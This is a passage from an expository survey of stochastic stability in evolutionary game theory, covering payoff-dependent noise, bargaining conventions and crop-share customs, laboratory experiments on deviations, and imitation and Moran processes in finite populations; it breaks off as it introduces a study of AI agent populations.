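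Blume also proves a converse, that for any g that is not skew-symmetric, the risk-dominated convention wins in some coordination game. But such noise does not overturn the result in every game. With a = 1.2, players treat the two actions differently, but convention 2 still wins because 6 − 4.8 is positive.

Skew-symmetry is enough only because payoffs change linearly with the share of players on each action, as they do when players meet at random. Suppose instead that the gain from joining a network is Δ(p) = −2 + 7p² when a share p has joined. People want to join once p exceeds √(2/7), or about 0.53. The basin for staying out is slightly larger, so uniform mistakes select staying out. The logit rule selects joining because the integral of Δ from 0 to 1 is 1/3, which is positive. Both kinds of noise are skew-symmetric, but they select different outcomes because the logit rule gives extra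 weight to states where the gain is large.

Noise can also come from differences in taste. In Myatt and Wallace's *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (2002), a newcomer with slightly random payoffs replaces one player each period and chooses a best reply given those payoffs. A newcomer who goes against a convention does so because of unusual preferences, not by mistake. As the random part of the payoffs shrinks, such choices become rare at different speeds in different states, which is the kind of difference Bergin and Lipman's result requires.

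If payoffs vary equally in both conventions, the risk-dominant one is still selected. Otherwise, selection depends on the volume of each basin, which combines its width with how unlikely players are to choose the other convention's action at each point. With only two players, one such choice upsets either convention, so width plays no part. In Bergin and Lipman's game, where the payoff advantages are 4 and 6, the criterion selects convention 1, the better one, if the standard deviation of payoffs is more than 1.5 times as large in convention 2 as in convention 1. People then leave convention 2 more often because, for some of them, it has lost its advantage.

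### Populations that mix revision rules

People in real groups are unlikely to all make mistakes in the same way. Blume showed that his result still holds if each player has a different skew-symmetric g. *Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) goes much further by allowing some players to respond to losses, others to imitate, and others to care about their neighbours' payoffs.

He relies on a property called asymmetry towards an action A. It compares two states, where everyone who plays B in the first plays A in the second. The second state is therefore at least as favorable to A as the first is to B. Asymmetry requires a switch to A in the second state to have no more resistance than the corresponding switch to B in the first. Peski proved in 2010 that if the whole process has this property, the convention on A is stochastically stable.

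Newton shows that it is enough to check the players one by one. When players use several rules, the resistance of a transition is the lowest that any of the rules gives it. Suppose a switch to B is easiest under a certain rule. If that rule is asymmetric towards A, the matching switch to A is at least as easy under it, and adding other rules cannot make that switch harder. The combined process is therefore asymmetric too. The argument holds whether different players follow different rules or one player alternates between them, and also when several players revise at once.

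The conditions on payoffs depend on what players respond to:

| What the player responds to | Sufficient conditions on A |
|---|---|
| Own gain or loss from switching | Risk-dominant |
| Others' gains and losses as well | Risk-dominant, and better for others when they are equally likely to play either action |
| Own current payoff, switching more readily when it is low | Payoff-dominant, and earns at least as much as B when the two meet |
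| Highest payoffs among other players | The same as for own current payoff |

The better computer in the dormitory meets all of these conditions. Some students could compare payoffs, some could grow restless whenever they do badly, and some could copy whoever is doing best, and the better computer would still be stochastically stable. (Newton's inequalities are weak, so the other convention may tie with it.)

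No action in Bergin and Lipman's game meets all of these conditions. Action 2 is risk-dominant, so it remains stochastically stable under any mixture of players who respond to their own gains and losses. But neither action qualifies for players who respond to their current payoff, because action 2 is not payoff-dominant and, when the two actions meet, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 4. Newton's theorem therefore does not settle the case that Bergin and Lipman used to reverse the selection. The laboratory studies that Newton cites do not rule out that case either, since they find that deviations are partly intentional.

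### Exploring less when payoffs are high

Designers of learning algorithms can choose how exploration depends on success. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study a rule under which players explore less the better they are doing. Each player has beliefs about how the others behave and plays an approximate best reply to them for a long stretch of time, called an epoch. The player then tests the beliefs against what happened and replaces them at random if they fail. If they pass, the player still replaces them with probability

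ξ^f(V),

where V is the player's discounted payoff under those beliefs, f is a positive increasing function, and ξ is a small number that plays the part of ε.

Wang and Wu prove that, under suitable conditions on the tests and beliefs, the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V) among the players. At an equilibrium, the player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to explore. Under Wang and Wu's assumptions, one player's exploration can make everyone's beliefs fail the next test, and the players can then land on any other equilibrium without further exploration. Leaving an equilibrium therefore has a resistance equal to its lowest f(V), wherever the players go next. As in the game with A, B and C, the tree with the least total resistance leaves out the exit with the highest resistance, so the process selects the equilibrium that is hardest to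 leave.

If exploration did not depend on payoffs, every exit would have the same resistance and all the equilibria would tie, so the selection here comes entirely from the dependence on the state. In Bergin and Lipman's game, this dependence would favor the equilibrium with payoff 8 over the one with payoff 6. Basin sizes would not matter, because a single exploration is enough to leave either equilibrium.

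Giving players different functions changes who benefits. Suppose one convention pays the row player 2 and the column player 1, and the other pays them 1 and 2. If f is the payoff per period for both players, its lowest value is 1 in either convention, so the two tie. If the row player's f is half the payoff, the lowest value is 1 in the first convention and 1/2 in the second, so the first is selected, which the row player prefers. Exploring more readily is an advantage in Wang and Wu's model, where the row player explores more often in the convention that pays that player less. In van Damme and Weibull's version of this game, column players make mistakes equally often in both conventions, and the row players, who make none, get the convention they prefer.

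Their main application is to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. For example, two firms with no costs might produce in whole units and face a price of 12 minus total output. In the one-period equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, and their total of 36 would be the most they can jointly make. But either could then earn 20 for one period by producing 4 instead.

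Firms that remember the last two periods can prevent this by returning to an output of 4 for two periods after any deviation. A deviation gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so it is unprofitable if the firms value next period's profit at more than about 62 percent of this period's. Producing 4 forever is still an equilibrium, but it gives the firms 16 instead of 18, so they explore more often there and leave it sooner.

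Wang and Wu prove a general version of this for firms that have long enough memories, are patient enough and observe one another's output accurately enough. If some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than the one-period equilibrium does, suitable learning parameters make every stochastically stable state collusive, meaning that the lowest profit among the firms is higher than in the one-period equilibrium. For identical firms, profits can get arbitrarily close to the highest that equal outputs allow. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum value, measured by the firms' own beliefs, because firms can always ignore the oldest period.

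None of the firms aims at joint profit, but the theorem assumes that they coordinate a good deal in how they learn. They must know the model, share the same epochs and restart the game together to collect data. The number of states also grows quickly with memory. As with other results about vanishing mistakes, the advantage of the selected outcome may be modest at realistic mistake rates. If f is one eighth of profit per period and ξ is 0.01, a firm explores with probability 10⁻⁴ in the competitive equilibrium and 10^(−4.5) in the collusive one, so collusion lasts only about three times as long.

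## Contracts and bargains: how the kind of mistake changes the division

When two sides have to agree on how to divide something, almost any division can become a convention, and each side would prefer a different one. Rare mistakes can select one division, but which one depends on what people do when they depart from the usual terms, and experimenters have tried to find out what that is.

### Demands on a pie

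Young first applied adaptive play to bargaining in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993). Suppose that each period a tenant and a landlord bargain over a harvest worth 1. They name their demands at the same time, in multiples of a small unit δ. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Any two positive demands that add up to exactly 1 form a strict equilibrium, because asking for more would leave both with nothing and asking for less would leave part of the harvest unclaimed. Each of these divisions is therefore a convention.

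Suppose tenants usually get x and landlords 1 − x. Now a share p of the landlords in a tenant's sample mistakenly demand δ more than usual. A tenant who still demands x gets it with probability 1 − p, while one who demands x − δ gets it for certain. Write u for the tenant's utility, with u(0) = 0. The tenant gives way once

p ≥ [u(x) − u(x − δ)] / u(x) ≈ δu′(x) / u(x).

If v is the landlord's utility, landlords likewise give way once the share of tenants in their sample who demand too much reaches about δv′(1 − x) / v(1 − x). The more a side gets, the fewer mistakes it takes to make it give way, because it has more to lose from a failed deal. Mistakes can also lead a side to demand more, but unless that side gets almost nothing, the share of mistakes needed in its sample does not shrink with δ.

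If both sides draw samples of the same size, the resistance of leaving a division depends on whichever side gives way first. It is largest where both give way equally soon:

u′(x) / u(x) = v′(1 − x) / v(1 − x).

This is the condition for maximizing u(x) × v(1 − x), the product of the two sides' gains. The division that maximizes this product is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Under any other division, one side has more than its Nash share and gives way first, so the exit that takes the fewest mistakes leads a step closer to the Nash solution. The tree of these exits leaves out only the one that takes the most mistakes, and the division at its root is stochastically stable. As δ shrinks, this division approaches the Nash solution.

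If the samples differ in size, each share has to be multiplied by the size of the sample. With samples of s for tenants and r for landlords, the process selects the division that maximizes u(x)^s × v(1 − x)^r. Sawa (2021) points out in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* that the sample sizes act as weights in Nash's product. The table shows this for a harvest of 12 units when both sides value each unit equally.

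| Tenant gets | Landlord gets | Mistakes before tenants give way (sample of 60) | Mistakes before landlords give way (sample of 60) | The same with a sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 10 |

When everyone samples 60 plays, it takes ten mistakes to upset the even split and at most nine to upset any other division. When landlords sample only 30, the hardest division to upset gives them 4 units and the tenants 8. People with little information change their expectations after a few unusual demands, and the other side benefits. Risk aversion has a similar effect. With equal samples, landlords whose utility is the square root of what they receive would also end up with a third of the harvest.

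Young reviews an experiment by Gallo that tests the effect of sample size. Groups of six buyers bargained over 17 tokens with a computerized seller for 50 rounds. The seller chose a best reply to a sample of eight earlier demands 95 percent of the time, and otherwise made a random demand. Buyers learned about the seller's earlier demands only through their neighbours in a network. In one network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands. In the other, a star, five of the six buyers had a single neighbour and saw only two. By the end, buyers in the first network demanded about 10 percent more than those in the star, as the theory predicts. Fifty rounds are too few to measure long-run shares, but the result shows that better-informed buyers demand more while a norm is forming.

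Later versions of the model keep Nash's product but change what goes into it. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, finds that patience can also act as a bargaining weight. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some players anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to that instead. This sometimes gives them an advantage, but the model still selects the Nash solution if everyone is equally well informed.

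Sawa's players dislike losses and give up an outside option when they start to bargain, so failing to agree feels like losing it. Suppose tenants give up an option worth 0.2, landlords give up nothing, and losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. A tenant who receives a share x then gains x − 0.2 + 2.25 × 0.2, or x + 0.25, from agreeing. The product of the two sides' gains, (x + 0.25)(1 − x), is largest at x = 0.375, so tenants get less than the half they would get with no outside option. Sawa shows that a sufficiently good outside option instead brings its owner more than half.

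### Contracts that both sides must name

In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) studied contracts that each side expects the other to insist on because they are customary. In his contract game, both sides get nothing unless they name the same contract. A tenant who asks for too little therefore gets nothing, just like one who asks for too much, whereas in the demand game a tenant who asks for too little still gets a deal.

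Suppose there are three possible contracts:

| Contract | Tenant gets | Landlord gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| T | 10 | 1 | 10 |

L is the Nash solution because it has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard way to define a reasonable bargain, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that is M, because each side could get at most 10 and M gives each 60 percent of that.

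Each person responds to what everyone on the other side did last period. As in the contract game over property norms in marriage, someone who gets w under the current contract switches to one worth w′ once a share w / (w + w′) of the other side proposes it. With uniform mistakes, the resistance is the smaller of the two sides' shares. For example, tenants would switch from L to T once 4/14 of landlords proposed T, whereas landlords would switch only once 10/11 of tenants did.

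The route that needs fewer mistakes requires landlords who are getting 10 to propose a contract that would give them 1. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, find such mistakes implausible in economic conflicts. They have in mind people who refuse the customary terms because they want better ones, such as employers who lock out workers they consider too demanding. In their model, people who deviate propose only contracts they prefer to the current one. These intentional deviations are still not best replies, since a lone deviant gets nothing. When all mistakes are of this kind, only the side that stands to gain can start a change, and the other side has to accept less.

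| Change | Uniform mistakes | Who makes them | Intentional mistakes | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L to M | 2/5 | Landlords | 5/8 | Tenants |
| L to T | 2/7 | Landlords | 10/11 | Tenants |
| M to L | 3/8 | Tenants | 3/5 | Landlords |
| M to T | 3/8 | Landlords | 6/7 | Tenants |
| T to L | 1/11 | Tenants | 5/7 | Landlords |
| T to M | 1/7 | Tenants | 5/8 | Landlords |

The nine trees have these total resistances:

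| Root | Tree | Uniform mistakes | Intentional mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | M→L, T→L | 0.466 | 1.314 |
| L | T→M, M→L | 0.518 | **1.225** |
| L | M→T, T→L | 0.466 | 1.571 |
| M | L→M, T→M | 0.543 | 1.250 |
| M | L→T, T→M | **0.429** | 1.534 |
| M | T→L, L→M | 0.491 | 1.339 |
| T | L→T, M→T | 0.661 | 1.766 |
| T | L→M, M→T | 0.775 | 1.482 |
| T | M→L, L→T | 0.661 | 1.509 |

Uniform mistakes select M, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and intentional mistakes select L, the Nash solution. With 40 people on each side, the margin is only one mistake in both cases. The best tree for M needs 18 uniform mistakes and the best tree for L needs 19. With intentional mistakes, the best tree for L needs 49 and the best tree for M needs 50.

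The same pattern holds when there are many contracts and neighbouring ones differ only slightly. With uniform mistakes, one side abandons a contract most easily when the other side proposes the contract that the first side likes best. The number of mistakes this takes depends on what fraction of its best payoff the first side already gets. The hardest contract to leave therefore gives both sides the same fraction, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

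With intentional mistakes, the easiest change is to a neighbouring contract. Suppose tenants get t and landlords f(t), and some tenants ask for δ more. Landlords give way when the share of such tenants reaches

f(t) / [f(t) + f(t + δ)] ≈ 1/2 − δf′(t) / 4f(t).

Tenants, in turn, give in to landlords who want to pay δ less when those landlords' share reaches about 1/2 + δ/4t. The two shares are equal where −f′(t)/f(t) = 1/t, the condition for maximizing t × f(t). But all these resistances are close to one half, so the small differences that decide the outcome show up only in a large population.

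In the demand game, uniform and intentional mistakes select the same division. The easiest ways to leave an equilibrium in this game already begin with people asking for more, so ruling out mistakes in which they ask for less doesn't change the result.

Intentional mistakes are more realistic than uniform ones, but they also make conventions last longer, so the long run takes even longer to arrive. People give up a better contract for a worse one only if more than half of the other side insists on it. With 40 people on each side, leaving L takes 25 intentional mistakes instead of 12 uniform ones, and leaving T takes 25 instead of 4.

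The selection of L also requires unintended mistakes to be extremely rare. If intentional mistakes have probability ε and all others ε^a, M remains the selected contract as long as a is below about 1.78, because routes through unintended mistakes remain easier than the alternatives. As in Bergin and Lipman's game, making some mistakes rarer by a constant factor does not change the selection in the limit.

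### Why it can help to be few

If only those who gain can start a change, smaller groups have an advantage. Suppose there are 20 tenants and 40 landlords. Replacing L with M now takes mistakes by only 13 tenants, and replacing M with T takes 18. The landlords need as many mistakes as before to move the other way.

| Selected contract | Mistakes in its best tree, 40 tenants | Mistakes in its best tree, 20 tenants |
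|---|---|---|
| L | 49 | 47 |
| M | 50 | 38 |
| T | 60 | 31 |

T is selected, although it gives landlords only 1 and has the lowest combined payoff of the three. As Naidu and colleagues explain, a given fraction of a small group is more likely to deviate at the same time by chance than the same fraction of a large group.

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) use this to explain how unequal customs, even inefficient ones, can persist for a long time without support from formal institutions. They show that such customs can be stochastically stable if deviations are sufficiently intentional and the subordinate class is much larger than the elite. The result depends on people deviating independently. A union that calls all its members out on strike at once can reach the threshold with a single decision, so large groups have more to gain from organizing.

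### When costly mistakes are rarer

Intentional mistakes may also become less likely as the payoff lost by making them increases. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018) combine intentional mistakes with the logit rule in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. The resistance is then the number of people who deviate multiplied by the payoff each gives up.

Tenants lose 4 each by deviating from L, so the change from L to M has a resistance of 5/8 × 4 = 2.5 per member of the population. Landlords lose 6 each by deviating from M, so the change from M to L has a resistance of 3/5 × 6 = 3.6. They lose only 1 each by deviating from T, so the change from T to M has a resistance of 5/8 × 1 = 0.625. The lowest-resistance tree for M has a total resistance of 2.5 + 0.625 = 3.125, compared with 3.6 + 0.625 = 4.225 for L, so M is selected again.

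When there are many closely spaced contracts, leaving any convention takes about half the population deviating, so the outcome depends on how much the deviants lose. The poorer side has less to lose, so the convention that is hardest to leave is the one that gives the poorer side as much as possible. This is the Egalitarian solution, in which both sides get the same.

| | Any mistake possible | Only intentional mistakes |
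|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Costlier ones rarer (logit) | Logit solution | Egalitarian |

The Logit solution was new, and under it a side can get less when the most it could get rises. Suppose the possible divisions between landlords and tenants lie on a straight line, and the most either side can get is 1. Each then gets 0.5. If the tenants' maximum rises to 1.1 and the landlords' stays the same, tenants get only about 0.47. This is because tenants are now more easily tempted when landlords mistakenly offer them their best possible contract, which undermines the conventions in which tenants do well.

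The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not change if we measure one side's payoffs in different units. The Egalitarian and Logit solutions do change, because the logit rule compares how much a mistake hurts a tenant with how much it hurts a landlord. The solution we should expect therefore depends partly on how people deviate, which is an empirical question.

### How people deviate in the laboratory

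In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play coordination games in networks without telling them how the network was arranged or what others were paid. The subjects chose a best reply to recent play in 96 percent of decisions. They deviated less often when deviating would reduce their payoff more, as under the logit rule, but their deviations also depended on their recent payoffs in ways that suggest trial and error. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little sign that deviations clustered.

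*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) reports an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong, run in twelve sessions of 20 people and 200 periods each. Every student played with all the others in their session. Two groups of students preferred different actions, but everyone gained from coordinating. More than 92 percent of choices were best replies to the previous period.

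The deviations were clearly directed. When the best reply was the action that group A preferred, members of A deviated in 1 to 7 percent of their choices, depending on the game, while members of B deviated in 18 to 35 percent. Students deviated less when the best reply paid more, but the payoff they could expect from deviating had no such effect. The logit rule depends on the difference between the two payoffs, so the results fit it only partly. They are closer to Bergin and Lipman's suggestion that people experiment less when they are doing well.

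Lim and Neary also found that the same people often deviated several times in a row. Students who had deviated in the previous round did so again 46 to 56 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 percent for everyone else. In exit surveys, some said they wanted to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. Standard models assume that mistakes are independent from one period to the next. Persistent protest makes it easier for enough people to be deviating at the same time, although each of them still has to start. Deviations also became less frequent as a session went on, whereas the models keep the mistake rate constant.

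Hwang and colleagues gave their subjects five contracts to choose from, because with only two actions it is hard to tell whether someone is trying to get a better deal or choosing carelessly. They split 100 students into five sessions of 200 periods, with ten students on each side of the bargain in each session. The students knew what each contract would pay them and what the other side had done in the last period. They were not told what the other side earned, so that they would not simply apply a norm of fairness they already held.

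More than 90 percent of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83 percent) could be read as intentional because they aimed at a better contract. But about 62 percent would have counted as intentional even if the subjects had picked among the alternatives at random, because many deviations took place under contracts that were poor for the person deviating, where most of the alternatives were better. The bias towards better contracts is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the 83 percent alone. In two of the six combinations of side and best reply with enough data, the difference from random choice was not statistically significant.

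Subjects also deviated less often when they had more to lose. On one side of the bargain, they deviated in 11 percent of choices when their best reply was one of the two contracts that paid them less, and in 2 percent when it was the one that paid them most. On the other side, the rates were 11 percent at the contract that paid least and 3 percent at the other two. In a contract game, someone who deviates alone gets nothing, so the loss equals the payoff given up. This experiment therefore cannot show whether people respond to their loss, as under the logit rule, or only to their current payoff, as Lim and Neary found.

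Since deviations seemed both intentional and sensitive to payoffs, Hwang and colleagues consider the Egalitarian solution the most likely long-run norm of the four. Three of their sessions settled on the Nash contract, one on the contract that is both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the Logit solution, and only one on the Egalitarian contract, but 200 periods are too few to show which convention would prevail in the long run. Their inference also relies on the theory for intentional mistakes, which does not apply in the limit if the remaining 17 percent of deviations stay a fixed proportion of the total as mistakes become rarer. An experiment at one level of noise cannot rule out that possibility.

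In three pilot sessions, the subjects could see the other side's payoffs, and all three groups reached the Egalitarian contract within a few periods. Hwang and colleagues suspect that these subjects applied a norm from outside the laboratory. That would explain why the groups reached the contract so quickly, but not how the norm arose.

### Half the crop

Contracts between landowners and farmers provide evidence over a longer time. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analyzed a 1995 survey of Illinois farms, 935 of which had contracts dividing the crop between tenant and landlord. Almost all of these contracts used one of three divisions, and the customary one varied by region.

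| Tenant's share of the crop | Northern Illinois (781 farms) | Southern Illinois (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

Soil in the south is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn a comparable income. But soil also varies widely within each region, and shares hardly change with it. In some counties, the best farms can produce nearly twice as much per acre as the worst, yet nearly all farms in the northern county of Tazewell used an even split. Southern tenants usually got a larger share than northern tenants on equally good soil.

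Young and Burke considered several explanations other than custom. Average wages were lower in the south, which counts against the explanation that landlords there had to offer tenants more to match better-paid work. Other contract terms varied too little to make up for an unsuitable share. Tenants nearly always supplied the machinery, and of roughly 760 contracts that split the crop evenly, 717 also split the cost of fertilizer evenly. If better farmers worked the better land, a fixed share could reward their skill, but good land should then produce even more than its soil predicts. Young reports that it does not, and that tenants on good land simply earn more.

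Simple fractions are also common elsewhere. In a survey of rice farmers in West Bengal in 1975–76, two thirds of the contracts split the crop evenly. Farms in the two places are so different that it would be a coincidence if competition led to exactly one half in both. Young and Burke think simple fractions attract bargainers by helping them avoid a long and unpleasant negotiation.

These findings fit a theory in which people follow local conventions and neighbouring regions can settle on different ones. They are weaker evidence for stochastic stability itself. The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show how often a custom changes or who starts the change. Young acknowledges that such data make it hard to separate the influence of neighbours from unobserved conditions that they share. He and Burke could not estimate how strongly farmers conform, because they lacked records of when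 each contract changed and what the neighbours were using at the time.

Researchers also can't tell from the shares which kind of mistake produced them. When both sides have the same opportunities and value money in the same way, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and Egalitarian solutions all divide the crop in half. To distinguish between these solutions, researchers would need customs that favor one side and estimates of what each side could have earned under other terms. Records of how such customs ended would help even more, because with uniform mistakes the side that loses from a change causes it by deviating, while with intentional mistakes the side that gains does.

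## Imitation in a finite population: when a single mutant can take over

The tenants and landlords in the bargaining models compared what each contract would pay them. People who cannot make that comparison can still copy whoever is doing well. When people imitate, rare mistakes may select a different convention, and in some models a single mutant can overturn a convention.

The following game shows how much depends on the way players copy:

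| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 5 | 1 |
| Play B | 4 | 3 |

A is payoff-dominant, but B is risk-dominant because it earns 3.5 on average against an even mixture, while A earns 3. When everyone plays everyone else and switches to the better action, as the ten students did, B has the larger basin of attraction and is selected.

### Luck in who meets whom

*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changes one assumption by having players meet a single random partner each period and then move towards the action whose users actually earned more on average.

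Suppose everyone plays B and two players switch to A by mistake. They will probably meet B-players, earn 1 each and switch back. But in a population of n, they meet each other with probability 1/(n − 1). In that case they earn 5 while everyone else earns 3, and the others copy them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move the population from B to A, however large it is.

Luck helps B much less. If k players in an all-A population switch to B, they do best when each meets an A-player and earns 4. The A-players then earn [5(n − 2k) + k] / (n − k) on average, which is below 4 only if k > n/5. So the number of mistakes needed to leave A grows with the population.

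| Players | Leave A, random pairs | Leave B, random pairs | Leave A, everyone plays everyone | Leave B, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 100 | 21 | 2 | 33 | 68 |

Robson and Vega-Redondo conclude that random pairing selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium and that the population reaches it relatively quickly. If all 100 players adopt the more successful action at once and the mistake rate is 0.001, they leave B after about 20,000 periods on average. Leaving B would require 68 players to make a mistake at the same time if everyone played everyone.

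The result needs a large enough population, as Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, points out. With four players, a lone B-mutant earns 4, while the three A-players earn 5, 5 and 1, or 3.67 on average. One mistake is then enough to leave A, and B is selected. Write a and b for what A earns against A and B, and c for what B earns against A. Miękisz proves that the risk-dominant action wins whenever

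n < (2a − b − c) / (a − c).

The bound is 5 here, but it can be much higher if B does nearly as well as A against A-players. If B earned 4.99 against them instead of 4, the bound would be 401.

The result also relies on mistakes being far rarer than lucky pairings. Suppose ten players are paired afresh 50 times before anyone switches. Two A-mutants come out ahead only if they meet in at least 27 of the 50 rounds, and the chance of that is about one in seven trillion. That chance doesn't shrink as mistakes become rarer, so leaving B still takes two mistakes while leaving A takes three, and A is selected in the limit. But the population spends more time at A than at B only if the mistake rate is below one in ten trillion.

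Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, trace the disagreement with Kandori and colleagues to this order of limits. Random pairing selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium for any finite number of rounds. But at a fixed mistake rate, and for all but unusual payoffs, more rounds bring the long-run shares closer to those in a population where everyone plays everyone.

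More players can have the same effect as more rounds, because luck in pairing averages out in a larger population. Miękisz's *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (2018) considers a low, fixed mistake rate with few players revising their actions at a time. Under these conditions, very small populations mostly play the risk-dominant action, larger ones the payoff-dominant action, and very large ones the risk-dominant action again.

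### One birth and one death

In the Moran process, a standard model of natural selection in a finite population, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. The chance of reproducing is proportional to payoff, and the individual that dies is chosen at random. The offspring inherits its parent's action unless it mutates. The model also describes people who copy others and are more likely to copy those who earn more.

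A mutant with a low payoff can still have offspring, so a single mutant can take over any uniform state, and every exit has a resistance of 1. With K actions, every tree therefore has a total resistance of K − 1, and all the uniform states are stochastically stable, even those that are not equilibria. Because counting mistakes produces a tie, the long-run shares of these states depend on how likely each mutant is to take over, which biologists call its fixation probability.

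Let i of the N players choose A, and write f_i for an A-player's average payoff against the others and g_i for a B-player's. The number of A-players rises by one if an A-player reproduces and a B-player dies:

P(i → i + 1) = [i f_i / (i f_i + (N − i) g_i)] × (N − i)/N.

It falls by one if the opposite happens:

P(i → i − 1) = [(N − i) g_i / (i f_i + (N − i) g_i)] × i/N.

Dividing the second by the first leaves g_i / f_i.

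Now let h_i be the chance that A takes over from i players if nobody else mutates, so h_0 = 0 and h_N = 1. This chance must equal its own average over the next step, which gives

h_(i+1) − h_i = (g_i / f_i) × (h_i − h_(i−1)).

The first increase, from h_0 to h_1, is the fixation probability of a single A-mutant, ρ_A. The last, from h_(N−1) to h_N, is the probability that A fails to take over when one B-player is left, which is the fixation probability of a single B-mutant, ρ_B. Multiplying the ratios of successive increases gives ρ_B = ρ_A × the product of g_i / f_i over i from 1 to N − 1.

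If both kinds of mutant are equally common, moves between the two uniform states balance when μ(all A) × ρ_B = μ(all B) × ρ_A. As mutations become rare, therefore,

μ(all A) / μ(all B) → (f_1/g_1) × (f_2/g_2) × … × (f_(N−1)/g_(N−1)).

For four players with the payoffs above, the calculation is short:

| A-players | A's payoff | B's payoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10/3 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 7/3 | 11/3 | 0.636 |
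| 3 | 11/3 | 4 | 0.917 |

The product is 0.175, so the population plays A about 15 percent of the time (0.175/1.175). A single A-mutant has a 6.5 percent chance of taking over, and a single B-mutant has a 37 percent chance. Each would have a 25 percent chance if payoffs made no difference. A's share does not shrink as mutations become rarer, but under best replies and uniform mistakes it goes to zero, because leaving A takes one mistake and leaving B takes four.

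A larger population makes the result more one-sided. With ten players, A's share is about 4 percent.

But the Moran process does not always favor the risk-dominant action. Suppose A earns 10 against A and 1 against B, while B always earns 5. A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet a population of 100 plays it only about 0.2 percent of the time. This happens because reproduction depends on the ratio of payoffs, and A-players earn about a fifth as much as B-players when A is rare but only about twice as much when it is common.

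Adding 100 to every payoff would raise A's share to about 60 percent without changing any best reply. The payoffs would then be nearly equal in proportion, which biologists call weak selection. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, show that if selection is weak enough, risk dominance decides between two actions in large populations, whatever the mutation rate. If payoffs represent offspring, the strength of selection depends on how much of an individual's reproduction the game accounts for. If they represent money, there is often no natural zero from which to measure their ratios.

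### From billions of states to one per action

*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) extends this calculation to any number of actions. Its theorem covers processes in which an unused action can appear only through mutation and in which, without mutation, the population always ends up using a single action.

Let εμ_ij be the chance that a single j-mutant appears in a population that plays i, and ρ_ij the chance that it takes over. Fudenberg and Imhof build a Markov chain that has only the K uniform states and moves from i to j with probability

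Λ_ij = μ_ij × ρ_ij.

If this smaller chain has a unique stationary distribution, the long-run shares of the full process approach it as ε goes to zero. With fifty players and ten actions, the full process has about 12.6 billion states, while the smaller chain has ten.

The proof uses the fact that as the mutation rate falls, the time a mutant takes to either take over or die out stays bounded. A second mutant therefore hardly ever appears before this happens. The population spends nearly all its time in uniform states and almost never contains more than two actions, so the dynamics with three or more actions don't affect the limit.

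The theorem gives actual shares of time, which the tree method does not. But these shares depend on details that the tree method can ignore. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, three actions are all strict equilibria. They compare equal mutation rates with a case in which players of the second action mutate a hundredth as often as the others:

| Players | Mutation rates | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
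|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equal | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 10 | Action 2 mutates less | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Equal | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| 50 | Action 2 mutates less | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

All exits have the same resistance, so constant factors affect the shares even in the limit, as they do at the threshold in Bergin and Lipman's game. These factors matter less with 50 players because the fixation probabilities differ much more.

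*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the theorem to games with separate roles. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof that also applies to more general imitation processes. Biologists still use the method to study cooperation, as in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025).

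### Farms that inherit their principles

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) applies the method to populations of AI agents whose written principles change over time. He asks whether agents that look after human interests can last when doing so slows their own growth.

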